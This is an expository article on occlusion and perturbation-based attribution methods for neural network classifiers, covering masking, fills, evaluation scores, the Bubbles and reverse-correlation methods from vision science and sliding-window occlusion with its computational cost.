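# Occlusion and perturbation-based attribution for neural networks

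## Hiding part of an input to explain a prediction

Occlusion and perturbation-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by hiding or altering part of the input, running the network again and recording how the output changes. Parts count as important if hiding or altering them changes the output a lot. Most of the work concerns networks that classify photographs, but the methods suit any input that comes in parts, such as the entries in a patient's record.

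People want such explanations because the networks are hard to read directly. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest had 60 million of them, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014). High accuracy also does not show what a network has learned. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) describes a hypothetical collection in which only the polar bear pictures contain snow. A classifier could label all of those pictures correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Covering the bear and leaving the snow is a direct way to test whether it does this.

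### From pixels to a target score

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 numbers. Its output is one number for each class it can recognise. The network first computes a raw score S for every class, which can be any positive or negative number. A final step called the softmax then converts the raw scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, give the formula for a class c:

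P(c) = exp(S(c)) / (sum of exp(S(k)) over all classes k)

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1. Other networks, used on pictures that contain several kinds of object, compute a separate probability for each class, and these need not add up to 1. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows a photograph of two birds for which a network gives 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person".

An attribution map gives each part of an image a number for its importance to the target score, which is the output being explained, usually the probability or raw score of a chosen class. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the network will respond to certain inputs. On this view, marking a dog's face as important means predicting that the "dog" score will fall when the face is hidden, and we can test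 that prediction by running the network on the altered image.

An attribution map shows which parts of a picture affect the network's prediction, and these may not be the parts a person would expect. In a photograph that a network had classified as chocolate sauce, Fong and Vedaldi's method picked out the spoon and not the jar full of sauce. When they covered each object by hand, covering the spoon lowered the chocolate sauce score more. They guess that the training pictures for this class contained more spoons than jars.

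Importance can also be negative. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) maps the importance of each part of an image, using positive values where removing the part lowers the network's confidence in the class and negative values where removing it raises that confidence. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face had positive values and parts of its body had negative ones, probably because the white body was evidence for the runner-up class, white wolf.

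### Masks and fills

A mask m is an array of values from 0 to 1, one per pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Something has to stand where the removed pixels were, since a classifier needs a complete grid of numbers. That replacement is the fill, a. If x is the original picture, the masked picture is

m·x + (1 − m)·a

with the calculation done pixel by pixel. For a pixel of brightness 200 and a grey fill of 128, m = 1 gives 200, m = 0 gives 128, and m = 0.5 gives 164, halfway between.

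In an invented example, a dog's face fills one quarter of a photograph, its body fills another, and a plain wall takes up the rest. The network's probability for "dog" is 0.9. Setting m to 0 over the face and to 1 everywhere else, with grey as the fill, lowers the probability to 0.3. The simplest attribution for the face is the drop, 0.6. Zintgraf and colleagues instead use the difference in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. The odds of "dog" fall from 9:1 to 3:7, which gives an attribution of about 4.4.

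The meaning of the drop depends on the target score. Suppose the network has two classes, with raw scores of 4.0 for dog and 1.8 for cat, which the softmax converts to a dog probability of 0.90. If covering the face cuts the dog score to 1.0 and leaves the cat score unchanged, the dog probability falls to 0.31. It also falls to 0.31 if the dog score stays at 4.0 and the cat score rises to 4.8. A probability can drop because its class lost evidence or because another class gained some, as Zintgraf and colleagues point out, and we cannot tell which from the probability alone.

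Their pictures of elephants show how a map changes when it is computed for probabilities instead of raw scores. The three top classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three raw scores looked much alike, since similar features identify every kind. The maps for the probabilities differed, and highlighted the ears as the feature that distinguished the top class from the other two.

Some researchers defend explaining a class's raw score, and others its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated pictures to represent a class, because a search can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' scores. But adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this fact to alter a classifier so that maps based on raw scores are badly wrong,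 while the probabilities and the maps based on them stay the same. Those maps came from a gradient method, but the same arithmetic applies to masking. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. Petsiuk and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi, and Dabkowski and Gal all explain the probability.

### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

Covering the dog's face tests whether the network needs it for its prediction. The opposite experiment keeps the face and covers everything else. Suppose the face alone on a grey background scores 0.6, and the face and body together score 0.8.

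A sufficient region is a part of the input that, kept alone, preserves the target score. A destroying region is a part whose removal makes the score collapse. Both definitions need a threshold. If a score of 0.8 or more counts as preserved, the dog's face (a quarter of the picture) is not sufficient, but the face and body together (half the picture) are. If a score of 0.3 or less counts as a collapse, the face by itself is a destroying region.

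The region that must be removed to destroy a prediction can also be larger than the region that is enough to produce it. Dabkowski and Gal look for the smallest region of each type. In their photograph of seals, a small patch with part of one whiskered face was enough for a "seal" probability above 90%, but destroying the prediction meant removing a much larger region, because all the evidence for seals had to go. Repeated evidence like this can mislead anyone who removes one part at a time. If a picture contains two equally clear seals, covering either one may change the prediction very little, so both will look unimportant.

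Fong and Vedaldi describe a "preservation game", the search for a small region of the input that is enough to maintain the prediction, and a "deletion game", the search for a small region whose removal destroys the prediction.

### Three choices, and what access they need

Anyone designing such a method has to decide what to hide, what to replace it with and how to summarise the resulting changes in score.

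Even a coarse 7 by 7 grid over a picture allows 2^49 combinations of hidden and visible cells, or about 563 trillion, which is too many to test. Researchers have instead slid a single patch across the picture, drawn masks at random, or used optimization to search for one good mask. They have filled the hidden area with a constant colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the picture, or new content from a generative model. Any of these fills can add misleading evidence, as when a green patch resembles grass. Researchers have summarized the results as the drop in score for each patch, the average score over all the masks that kept a given pixel, or the best mask found.

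In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 methods by a similar set of choices. They treat the output under study as a separate choice and count the selection of which parts to hide as part of the summary.

The basic experiment needs only black-box access, which is the ability to run the network without seeing its weights, gradients or activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output). The computation it requires is measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on one input.

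Someone with full access to the network can make an attribution map with much less computation by using the gradient of the target score. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each pixel's value changes, and a single backward pass computes it for all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues made attribution maps this way, taking the largest absolute value among a pixel's three colour channels as its importance. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not reflect the effect of a large one, such as deleting a face. Fong and Vedaldi add that if a classifier only computes a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular image.

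Masking methods can also use gradients. Fong and Vedaldi use the network's gradients to search for a good mask, and Dabkowski and Gal need a differentiable classifier to train their masking model. Both papers have "black box" in the title, so a method called "black box" may still need gradients.

### Measuring whether a map is any good

Most tests use one of three collections of photographs:

- ImageNet, in the version used for its yearly contest, has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.
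- PASCAL VOC, which Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues describe in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, has 20 classes in photographs from the website Flickr, with boxes drawn around the objects.
- COCO, from Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, has 328,000 everyday scenes with outlines around 2.5 million objects, and averages 7.7 objects per image against 3.0 for ImageNet and 2.3 for PASCAL.

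*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game. The tester chooses a class present in the picture, makes an attribution map for it and finds the map's highest point. That point is a hit if it lies on a labelled object of the class or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the fraction of points that are hits, calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

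Large, central objects make the pointing game easy. Always pointing at the middle of the image scores 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set and 27.7% on COCO, so a score of 75% on VOC is little evidence that a method works well. Zhang and colleagues also report results on a difficult subset, where the objects of the named class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. On this subset, pointing at the middle scores 42.6% for VOC and 19.4% for COCO.

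Localisation error is the percentage of pictures in which the map fails to match the object's position and extent closely enough. The tester keeps the part of the map above some threshold, draws the tightest box around it and compares this with a box that a person drew. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it must exceed 0.5. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 30 pixels, they share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, so the overlap is 0.54 and the attempt passes. If they are offset by 40 pixels, the overlap is 0.43 and the attempt fails.

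Both measures score a map by its agreement with human labels, so they can penalize a map that describes the network correctly. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network relies on the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but scores lower. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that require no human labels. For the deletion score, the tester removes pixels in batches, from most to least important according to the map, and runs the network after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of the target score against the share of pixels removed. Lower is better, because a good map ranks first the pixels whose removal reduces the target score most. For the insertion score, the tester starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds the original pixels back in the same order, so a larger area is better.

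A small example uses the dog photograph, cut into quarters. One map ranks the face first, then the body, then the two quarters of wall. A worse map ranks the wall first, then the face, then the body. The scores are again invented, and each area is calculated by joining the points with straight lines.

| Share of pixels removed or added | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
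| Deletion, face ranked first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, wall ranked first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Insertion, face ranked first | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Insertion, wall ranked first | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

Like the maps, these scores depend on the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because a classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for a small blurred patch. For insertion, they started with a blurred picture to avoid sharp edges around the first pixels restored. Both scores remain in wide use, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method on them directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the warning about the fill. When *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 methods by deletion score, changing the fill changed their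 ranking.

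## Random noise and random windows in vision research, 1971 to 2004

Long before anyone trained a large neural network, psychologists faced a black-box problem, because they could record a person's answer to a picture but could not see how the person had used the picture to reach it. Some of them randomly altered the image or sound on each of thousands of trials, then worked out which alterations went with which answers. One trial corresponds to one forward pass of a network, but it takes far longer, and people get tired.

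### Reverse correlation

The first experiments were on hearing. In a history of the method, Ahumada describes a project from 1967 in which a listener heard the same noisy tape repeatedly and rated whether a tone was present. When there was a tone, the ratings followed the energy in a very narrow band of frequencies. When there was only noise, they followed a wider band. This difference contradicted the theory that listeners apply a single fixed filter.

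Tape gave experimenters little control over the noise. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell generated tones and noise by computer, so they knew the energy at each frequency on every trial and could relate it to listeners' ratings by linear regression. In this study and a 1975 follow-up, listeners gave the most weight to the tone's own frequency. Frequencies above and below it had negative weights, so extra energy there made listeners less inclined to report a tone. In the 1990s Ahumada applied the approach to vision, using a task in which people judged whether two line segments were aligned.

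The visual version is now usually called reverse correlation. On each trial the experimenter shows one of two pictures, X or Y, after adding a random amount of brightness to every pixel. The person answers "X" or "Y", and the experimenter stores the answer together with that trial's noise field, the full set of random amounts. After thousands of trials the experimenter sorts the noise fields into four piles, according to the picture shown and the answer given, and averages each pile. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, give the formula for the result, the classification image C:

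C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

N_YX is the average noise field on trials where the picture was Y and the answer was "X", and the other three terms follow the same pattern. The formula therefore subtracts the noise that went with "Y" answers from the noise that went with "X" answers.

To see what C measures, we need a model of the person, usually a noisy linear observer. This observer holds a template T with one weight per pixel, multiplies each pixel of the noisy picture by its weight, and adds up the products. The model also adds internal noise Z to the sum, because people do not always give the same answer to the same picture. The observer answers "X" if the total, s, reaches a fixed criterion, and "Y" otherwise.

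The noise N_i at pixel i adds T_i × N_i to the total. If T_i is positive, bright noise at that pixel raises s, so the trials answered "X" will contain slightly more bright noise there than the trials answered "Y". Suppose the noise is Gaussian, independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere, with variance σ². Then for either picture,

average of N_i on trials answered "X" = T_i × λ × σ² / (standard deviation of s)

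where λ is the average distance of s above its mean on those trials, in standard deviations. Only T_i varies from pixel to pixel, so the average noise field is a copy of the template multiplied by a constant. On trials answered "Y", λ is negative and the copy is inverted. Subtracting one from the other leaves a stronger copy, so the expected value of C is kT for some constant k.

For example, suppose three pixels have weights 3, 0 and −1, the noise has variance 1, the internal noise has variance 6, and the observer answers "X" half the time. The variance of s is 9 + 0 + 1 + 6 = 16, so its standard deviation is 4, and λ is about 0.8. The average noise is then 0.6, 0 and −0.2 on trials answered "X", and the same values with opposite signs on trials answered "Y". The difference is 1.2, 0 and −0.4, which is the template times 0.4. More internal noise would shrink that 0.4 without changing the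 pattern, so the experimenter would need more trials to detect it.

The method needs many trials. Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (*Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, 2013) point out that the minimum is one trial per unknown weight and that a usable image takes many more. To estimate 1,380 weights, they had each listener hear 10,000 noisy recordings of "aba" or "ada", which took about three hours spread over a week. Gosselin and Schyns, the inventors of Bubbles, asked three people whether they could see the letter S in images that contained only random noise. That experiment took 20,000 trials over two weeks, according to Compton, Roop and colleagues (*Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation*, 2022). Duwell and Greenberg (*Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments*, 2026) still put the usual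 requirement at 5,000 to 10,000 trials.

Reverse correlation can reveal that people use parts of a picture that are empty. Gold, Murray, Bennett and Sekuler showed this in 2000 with Kanizsa squares, in which four discs, each with a wedge cut out, make people see the edges of a square that isn't drawn. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin. When people judged whether the square was fat or thin, their classification images had weight along the illusory edges, in the blank space between the discs.

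### Bubbles

Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns published Bubbles in 2001. The method removes most of the picture and leaves a few randomly placed windows, so it uses a mask as defined in the previous section, with grey as the fill. Gosselin (2017) called it "a brute-force experimental technique" in *Fifteen years of research in high-level vision with classification images*.

Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, applied it to faces. They had greyscale photographs of five men and five women, each with a neutral and a happy expression, and 45 students who first learned to name all ten people. One group of 15 then had to identify each face, another had to say whether it was male or female, and the third had to say whether it was expressive. Each trial used a new stimulus, which they made as follows:

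1. Split the photograph into six layers of detail, from broad shading to fine lines. The layers are bands of spatial frequency, measured in cycles per face, which is the number of light-dark alternations that fit across the face. They were centred on 2.81, 5.62, 11.25, 22.5, 45 and 90 cycles.
2. Keep the coarsest layer whole as a background, because an earlier study had found that it does not help to identify a face.
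3. Cover each of the other five layers with a grey mask and open windows in it at random places. Each window is a Gaussian blob, fully clear in the middle and fading to grey at the edge. Window size depends on the layer, so that every window shows about three cycles: the standard deviation runs from 2.15 degrees of visual angle for the coarsest masked layer to 0.13 for the finest, in a picture 5.72 degrees wide. Finer layers get more windows, which keeps the average area on view the same.
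4. Add the layers back together and show the result.
5. Adjust the total number of windows to keep the person at about 75% correct.

The last step matters because the analysis compares right answers with wrong ones, and someone who is always right or only guessing provides no useful comparison.

Each person did 1,000 trials, and Bonnar and colleagues analysed the last 500. For each layer they added up the masks from the trials with a correct answer, added up the masks from all trials, and divided the first sum by the second at every pixel:

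B = (sum of masks on correct trials) / (sum of masks on all trials)

The value at a pixel is roughly the share of correct answers among the trials in which that pixel was visible. Suppose a person's overall accuracy is 0.75. If windows exposed the left eye in 200 trials and the person answered correctly in 176 of them, the eye scores 0.88. If windows exposed the forehead in another 200 trials and the person answered correctly in 150, the forehead scores 0.75, so seeing it made no difference. RISE, from 2018, computes a weighted average of nearly the same form for networks, using the target score in place of correct and incorrect answers.

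The three tasks gave different maps of the same faces:

| Task | Windows needed for 75% correct | Parts used in the finest layer | Most used band (cycles per face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 33 | Eyes, mouth and chin | 11.25 to 22.5 |
| Gender | 20 | Eye on the left of the picture | 5.62 to 22.5 |
| Expressive or not | 15 | Mouth | 5.62 to 11.25 |

People needed the most windows and used the most features when judging identity, with both eyes and the mouth important at every scale. They neglected the eyes when judging expression. The maps for the three tasks differed most at the finest scale and least at the coarsest, where all three covered the whole face.

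Bonnar and colleagues also ran the procedure on an ideal observer, a program that compared the visible pixels with stored copies of the faces and chose the best match. Its maps show where the photographs contain information, whether or not people use it. They only partly matched the human maps, so people were not simply using the places where the faces differed most.

The number of windows a person needs is a useful measurement in itself. Faghel-Soubeyrand, Lecomte and colleagues (2020), in *Abnormal visual representations associated with confusion of perceived facial expression in schizophrenia*, ran 30,000 trials with people who had both schizophrenia and social anxiety disorder and with a comparison group. The patients needed an average of 130 windows to recognise expressions, compared with 90 for the comparison group. The maps showed that the patients relied on the mouth alone, while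 the comparison group also used the eyes.

### The 2004 dispute

In *Troubles with bubbles*, Murray and Gold made two objections, one mathematical and one experimental.

They first worked out what Bubbles measures when the person is a noisy linear observer. Let I_X and I_Y be the two pictures and W the mask. The observer sees I_X × W and weights it by T, which gives the same total as looking at the mask alone with the template T × I_X. The observer answers "X" correctly when that total is high, so on those trials the windows tend to lie where T × I_X is large. A correct "Y" needs a low total, so on those trials the windows tend to lie where T × I_Y is small. Bubbles pools the two kinds of correct trial, and the expected map is

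E[B] = u + v × blur(blur(T × (I_X − I_Y)))

where u and v are constants and each blur has the shape of one window. There are two blurs because a window exposes a patch and not a point, and because the map then records the whole patch. The result assumes that the observer has no bias towards either answer and that s varies equally for both pictures.

The term I_X − I_Y is zero wherever the two pictures are identical, so the map shows nothing there, whatever the observer's weights. Suppose three places have weights 3, 2 and −1, and the pictures differ there by 1, 0 and 1. The products are 3, 0 and −1, so the second place disappears although the observer relies on it. A classification image would show all three weights. An experimenter who has a classification image, both pictures and the window shape can calculate what Bubbles would have found, but can't calculate the weights from a Bubbles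 map where the pictures are identical.

Gosselin and Schyns had described the two methods as complementary. They said that reverse correlation finds the information a person represents, and Bubbles finds the part of it that is also available in the stimulus. Murray and Gold's formula makes this account precise for linear observers, but they argued that the account can break down for others. In the line-alignment task, one line may stay in the same place on every trial and so carry no information about the answer. People still need it to judge where the other line is, so it could appear in a Bubbles map.

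Murray and Gold's second objection is that the windows may change how people do the task, which is a more serious problem for anyone who hides parts of an input. They tested this with the fat and thin Kanizsa figures. Three students saw the figures for 200 milliseconds through an average of about 30 small windows, over two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials. In one condition the discs formed an illusory square, and in the other they all faced the same way and formed no shape.

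All eight earlier observers, three from the 2000 study and five whom Murray tested later, had seen whole figures with added noise and judged the second type by a single disc. The three students, who saw the figures through windows, all used two or three discs. Murray and Gold attribute this to the students using whichever piece happened to be visible. For the illusory square, one student relied on a single disc, whereas all the earlier observers had used one or two whole sides. The Bubbles maps were also necessarily blank between the discs, because a window onto empty grey shows only grey, so they could not have shown that people use illusory edges.

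Murray and Gold thought it unlikely that the added noise, rather than the windows, had changed people's behaviour. As noise power increases from almost none to a great deal, the contrast energy people need to do this task (a measure that grows with the square of the contrast) rises roughly linearly. They took that as strong evidence that people use the same strategy at all noise levels.

Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated the problem in 2001 and checked for it by showing people whole faces, only the parts Bubbles had marked as useful, or only the remaining parts. People did about as well with the useful parts as with whole faces, and much worse with the rest. Murray and Gold replied that this does not show which parts people use when the whole face is visible. If any of several features is enough for the task, a person may normally look at only one or two. Windows force the person to use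 a different one on each trial, so all of them end up on the map. In this report's terms, the check showed that the marked parts were a sufficient region, but not that observers normally rely on all of it. The check also equalised total contrast across the three conditions, which gave the useful parts more contrast when they appeared alone.

Gosselin and Schyns answered in the same issue of *Vision Research*, under the title "No troubles with bubbles". Murray and Gold (2004), in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, take up their arguments in turn:

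- **The linear model.** Gosselin and Schyns called it "not sufficiently general in scope to impose any prescriptive standards" on research into categorisation. Murray and Gold agreed that it is incomplete but defended it as a good first approximation, and noted that nobody had offered any other rigorous analysis of Bubbles.
- **Recovering the template.** Gosselin and Schyns accepted the formula but proposed a way round it: use windows one pixel wide, which removes the blur, and then divide the map by I_X − I_Y. Murray and Gold replied that people often do use places where the difference is zero, such as landmarks and illusory edges. Where the difference is merely close to zero, dividing by it magnifies the statistical noise until the estimate is useless.
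- **Changed strategies.** Gosselin and Schyns reported a face experiment in which the two methods gave roughly similar results. Murray and Gold disputed how they had calculated the classification image, and added that one task without a problem cannot cancel a task with one. The reply had not discussed the Kanizsa experiment.
- **Natural occlusion.** Gosselin and Schyns argued that people are used to seeing objects partly hidden. Murray and Gold answered that everyday objects hide large continuous areas, and that nobody normally recognises a face through 25 small holes.

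Gosselin and Schyns also reported that recognition behaved regularly as they varied the number of windows, but they used 400 to 700 very small windows in this test, compared with about 25 in earlier experiments. Murray and Gold thought that so many windows would give people little reason to change strategy, and that the result was therefore weak evidence about Bubbles as researchers had practised it. Using many small windows did resemble the remedy Murray and Gold proposed, which was to multiply each pixel's contrast by a random number close to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. This would keep the whole picture visible. For a linear observer, the resulting map would contain the same information as a Bubbles map.

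The proof covers linear observers, and Murray and Gold acknowledged that nothing was known about what Bubbles measures in nonlinear ones, which include deep networks. Their point about redundancy does not depend on linearity, so it applies to deep networks too. In a picture with two equally clear seals, random windows will often expose only one of them, so both will look important. Covering one seal at a time leaves the other visible, so both will look unimportant. The Kanizsa experiment shows that windows can mislead, but it had only three observers and one task, so it cannot show how often they do.

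### Bubbles on a deep network

Karimi-Rouzbahani, Bagheri and Ebrahimpour (2017), in *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, ran Bubbles on people and on a network with the same pictures. They expected the two to differ because of earlier work on minimal images, the smallest crops that people can still recognise. They rendered computer models of two sports cars and a truck in 13 views that varied in position, size and rotation. Thirteen people learned to tell the two sports cars apart, and another nine learned to tell one of the sports cars from the truck. Each person then saw 7,800 masked pictures for 50 milliseconds each. The masks had 10 to 25 windows, a number adjusted to keep accuracy near 75%.

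The network was AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues recorded its activations for a masked picture, correlated them with its activations for each of the 26 unmasked pictures, and took the car in the best match as the network's answer, rather than using its own class scores. They did this separately for the third and seventh of its eight layers. The test needs access to activations, so it is not a black-box test. An ideal observer made the same comparison on raw pixels. The researchers then built Bubbles maps from the right and wrong answers, as they had for people.

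AlexNet's third layer was correct on about 78% of the masked pictures, close to people's 75% to 76%, but it relied on different parts of the cars. Some parts that helped people, such as a front wheel or a bumper, still helped when the car moved or turned. The parts that helped the network changed from view to view, as they did for the ideal observer. People differed widely from one another, and they relied less on the same parts across views when the two cars were more alike.

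Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues conclude that human recognition involves more than a fixed series of feature-extraction steps. The experiment more firmly supports a narrower claim, that two systems can be equally accurate on the same masked pictures while depending on different parts of them. The best-match rule may have favoured features tied to one view, because it compared each masked picture with stored views of the cars. AlexNet had also learned from ordinary photographs, which don't look like a car seen through a few soft-edged holes.

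Work on rats supports the same conclusion. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* compares Bubbles results from rats and from VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and finds that the rats' strategy varied less with the view than the network's did. Here the network's answers came from linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations, so the difference does not depend on a best-match rule.

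A network can also resemble people in which parts of a face it uses. In *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus*, Méndez, Celeghin and colleagues (2022) built a network to imitate this small midbrain structure, which receives signals directly from the eye, and trained the network to sort faces into happy, sad and neutral. Bubbles showed that it depended mainly on the mouth for happy faces and on the eyes and eyebrows for sad ones. They compared this only with published human results, which also give the mouth as the most important region for happy faces. They then covered one small part of each face at a time with a grey patch and measured the change in the network's score. The results agreed closely with those from Bubbles. Hiding the mouth sharply reduced recognition of happy faces, and hiding other areas had little effect.

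## Sliding-window occlusion from 2013

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier finds the object it names or relies on the scene around it. They covered one square of a photograph and moved the square step by step across the whole picture. This procedure, now called occlusion sensitivity analysis, leaves most of the picture visible, whereas Bubbles hides most of it and leaves a few windows open.

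### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus trained a modified AlexNet on the ImageNet photographs. Each of the network's first five layers slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly the filter responds at each position. The fifth layer has 256 of these maps.

For each photograph they ran the network on the whole picture and found the fifth-layer feature map with the strongest response. They then moved a grey square over the picture and made three records at every position:

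- the total activity in that feature map
- the probability of the correct class
- the most probable label

Plotting each record against the position of the square gives three maps. Recording the probability and the label requires only black-box access, but recording the activity requires access to the network's internals.

Zeiler and Fergus published three examples. The first is a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face with the square reduced the feature map's activity and sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". The predicted label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball visible. The probability map alone would not have shown which label replaced "Pomeranian".

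The second example is a car with text on it. The strongest feature map responded to the text, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel, so a feature can respond strongly and still matter little to the answer. The labels in the version that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014 were "car wheel", "racer", "cab" and "police van". The correct one was probably "car wheel", which makes the result less surprising.

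The third picture contains several objects. Its strongest feature map responded to faces, but covering the dog, an Afghan hound, lowered the probability of the correct class the most. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, not just the strongest.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, because the probability of the correct class fell significantly when the square covered the object. They showed this in three pictures, which are too few to tell how often it happens.

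They also used the square to check another technique from the same paper, which projects a feature map's activity back to the pixels to show the pattern that caused it. Covering that pattern reduced the feature map's activity, as it should if the projection was right.

### Matching face parts in five dogs

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion for a second question: does a network treat the left eye of one dog like the left eye of another, although nobody has taught it about eyes? They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For dog i, they subtracted the network's features for the covered picture from its features for the whole picture:

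ε(i) = x(i) − x̃(i)

They kept only the sign of each change and compared every pair of dogs by Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ:

Δ = sum over all pairs of different dogs of H(sign ε(i), sign ε(j))

Suppose covering the left eye changes three features by +2, −1 and +0.5 in one dog, and by +1, −3 and −0.2 in another. The signs differ in one place out of three. A lower score means that hiding the part had a more consistent effect across dogs. The reported averages appear to be shares of all the features:

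| Part hidden | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Left eye | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Nose | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Random part | 0.107 | 0.073 |

At layer 5, hiding an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than hiding a random part. The nose result is less certain because the nose and random scores each have an error of 0.017. At layer 7 the scores hardly differ, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish breeds. Zeiler and Fergus take the layer 5 scores as evidence that the network matches parts to some degree. But position may explain some of the effect, since layer 5 features correspond to particular places in the picture, and eyes are probably in similar places in five frontal portraits.

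### The algorithm

Zeiler and Fergus did not give the size of their square or the distance it moved at each step. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, had to take the details from a software package instead. A common version goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole picture and record the target score.
2. Choose a window size, a stride (the distance between one position and the next) and a fill.
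3. Put the window in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, run the network and record the drop in the target score.
4. Move the window right by one stride and repeat. At the end of the row, go back to the left edge and move down by one stride.
5. Give each pixel the average drop over all the windows that contained it.

If f is the target score, x the picture and x(k) the picture with window k covered, the attribution of pixel p is

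A(p) = average of [f(x) − f(x(k))] over all windows k that contain p

The averaging spreads importance to neighbouring pixels. Suppose only the middle pixel in a strip of five affects the target score, and a window covers two pixels at a time with a stride of one. If the four windows cause drops of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the pixels score 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The second and fourth pixels get half of the middle pixel's score even though they have no effect on the target score. If each pixel adds its own amount to the target score, the map shows the pixels' true contributions blurred twice by the shape of the window, like the double blur that Murray and Gold found in Bubbles.

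Scores for pixels near the border are averaged over fewer windows. With a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under 64 windows, but a corner pixel lies under one.

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) released software that lets users set the window size and stride separately for height and width. It can also fill the window with random pixels instead of a single colour.

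### What it costs

Each position takes one forward pass. For a square picture with sides of n pixels, a window of w pixels and a stride of d, the number of positions is

((n − w)/d + 1)²

with the division rounded down. A 64-pixel window at stride 8 on a 224-pixel picture has (224 − 64)/8 + 1 = 21 positions in each direction, so the map takes 21 × 21 = 441 forward passes, plus one for the whole picture. At stride 1 there are 161 positions in each direction, which makes 25,921 passes. On a machine that can process 500 pictures a second, the first map would take under a second and the second about 52 seconds.

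The stride affects the number of passes much more than the window size does. Reducing the window from 64 pixels to 16 at stride 8 raises the count only from 441 to 729, while halving the stride roughly quadruples it. Covering every pixel separately takes 50,176 passes. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that this can take several hours per picture, and they describe patches of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels as common. Non-overlapping patches of 10 by 10 need only roughly 500 passes. The passes are independent, so a computer can run many at once. The gradient methods described earlier need a single forward and backward pass.

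### Choosing the window and the stride

A small window can miss evidence, because the network may recognise a dog's eye from the parts that stay visible, or may not need the eye at all. The map then shows only small drops, even over the dog. A large window removes whole features but blurs them together. At stride 1, a single important pixel produces a bright patch up to 127 pixels wide with a 64-pixel window, and up to 31 with a 16-pixel window. If their effects add up, two equally important points less than one window apart merge into a single plateau, so a viewer could not tell whether the network used an eye, the nose or the space between them.

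The stride sets how finely the map samples the picture. If it equals the window size, each pixel lies under exactly one window, and the map is a grid of flat blocks. An eye on the border between two blocks may then look unimportant, because no window hides all of it. If the stride is larger than the window, the window never covers some pixels.

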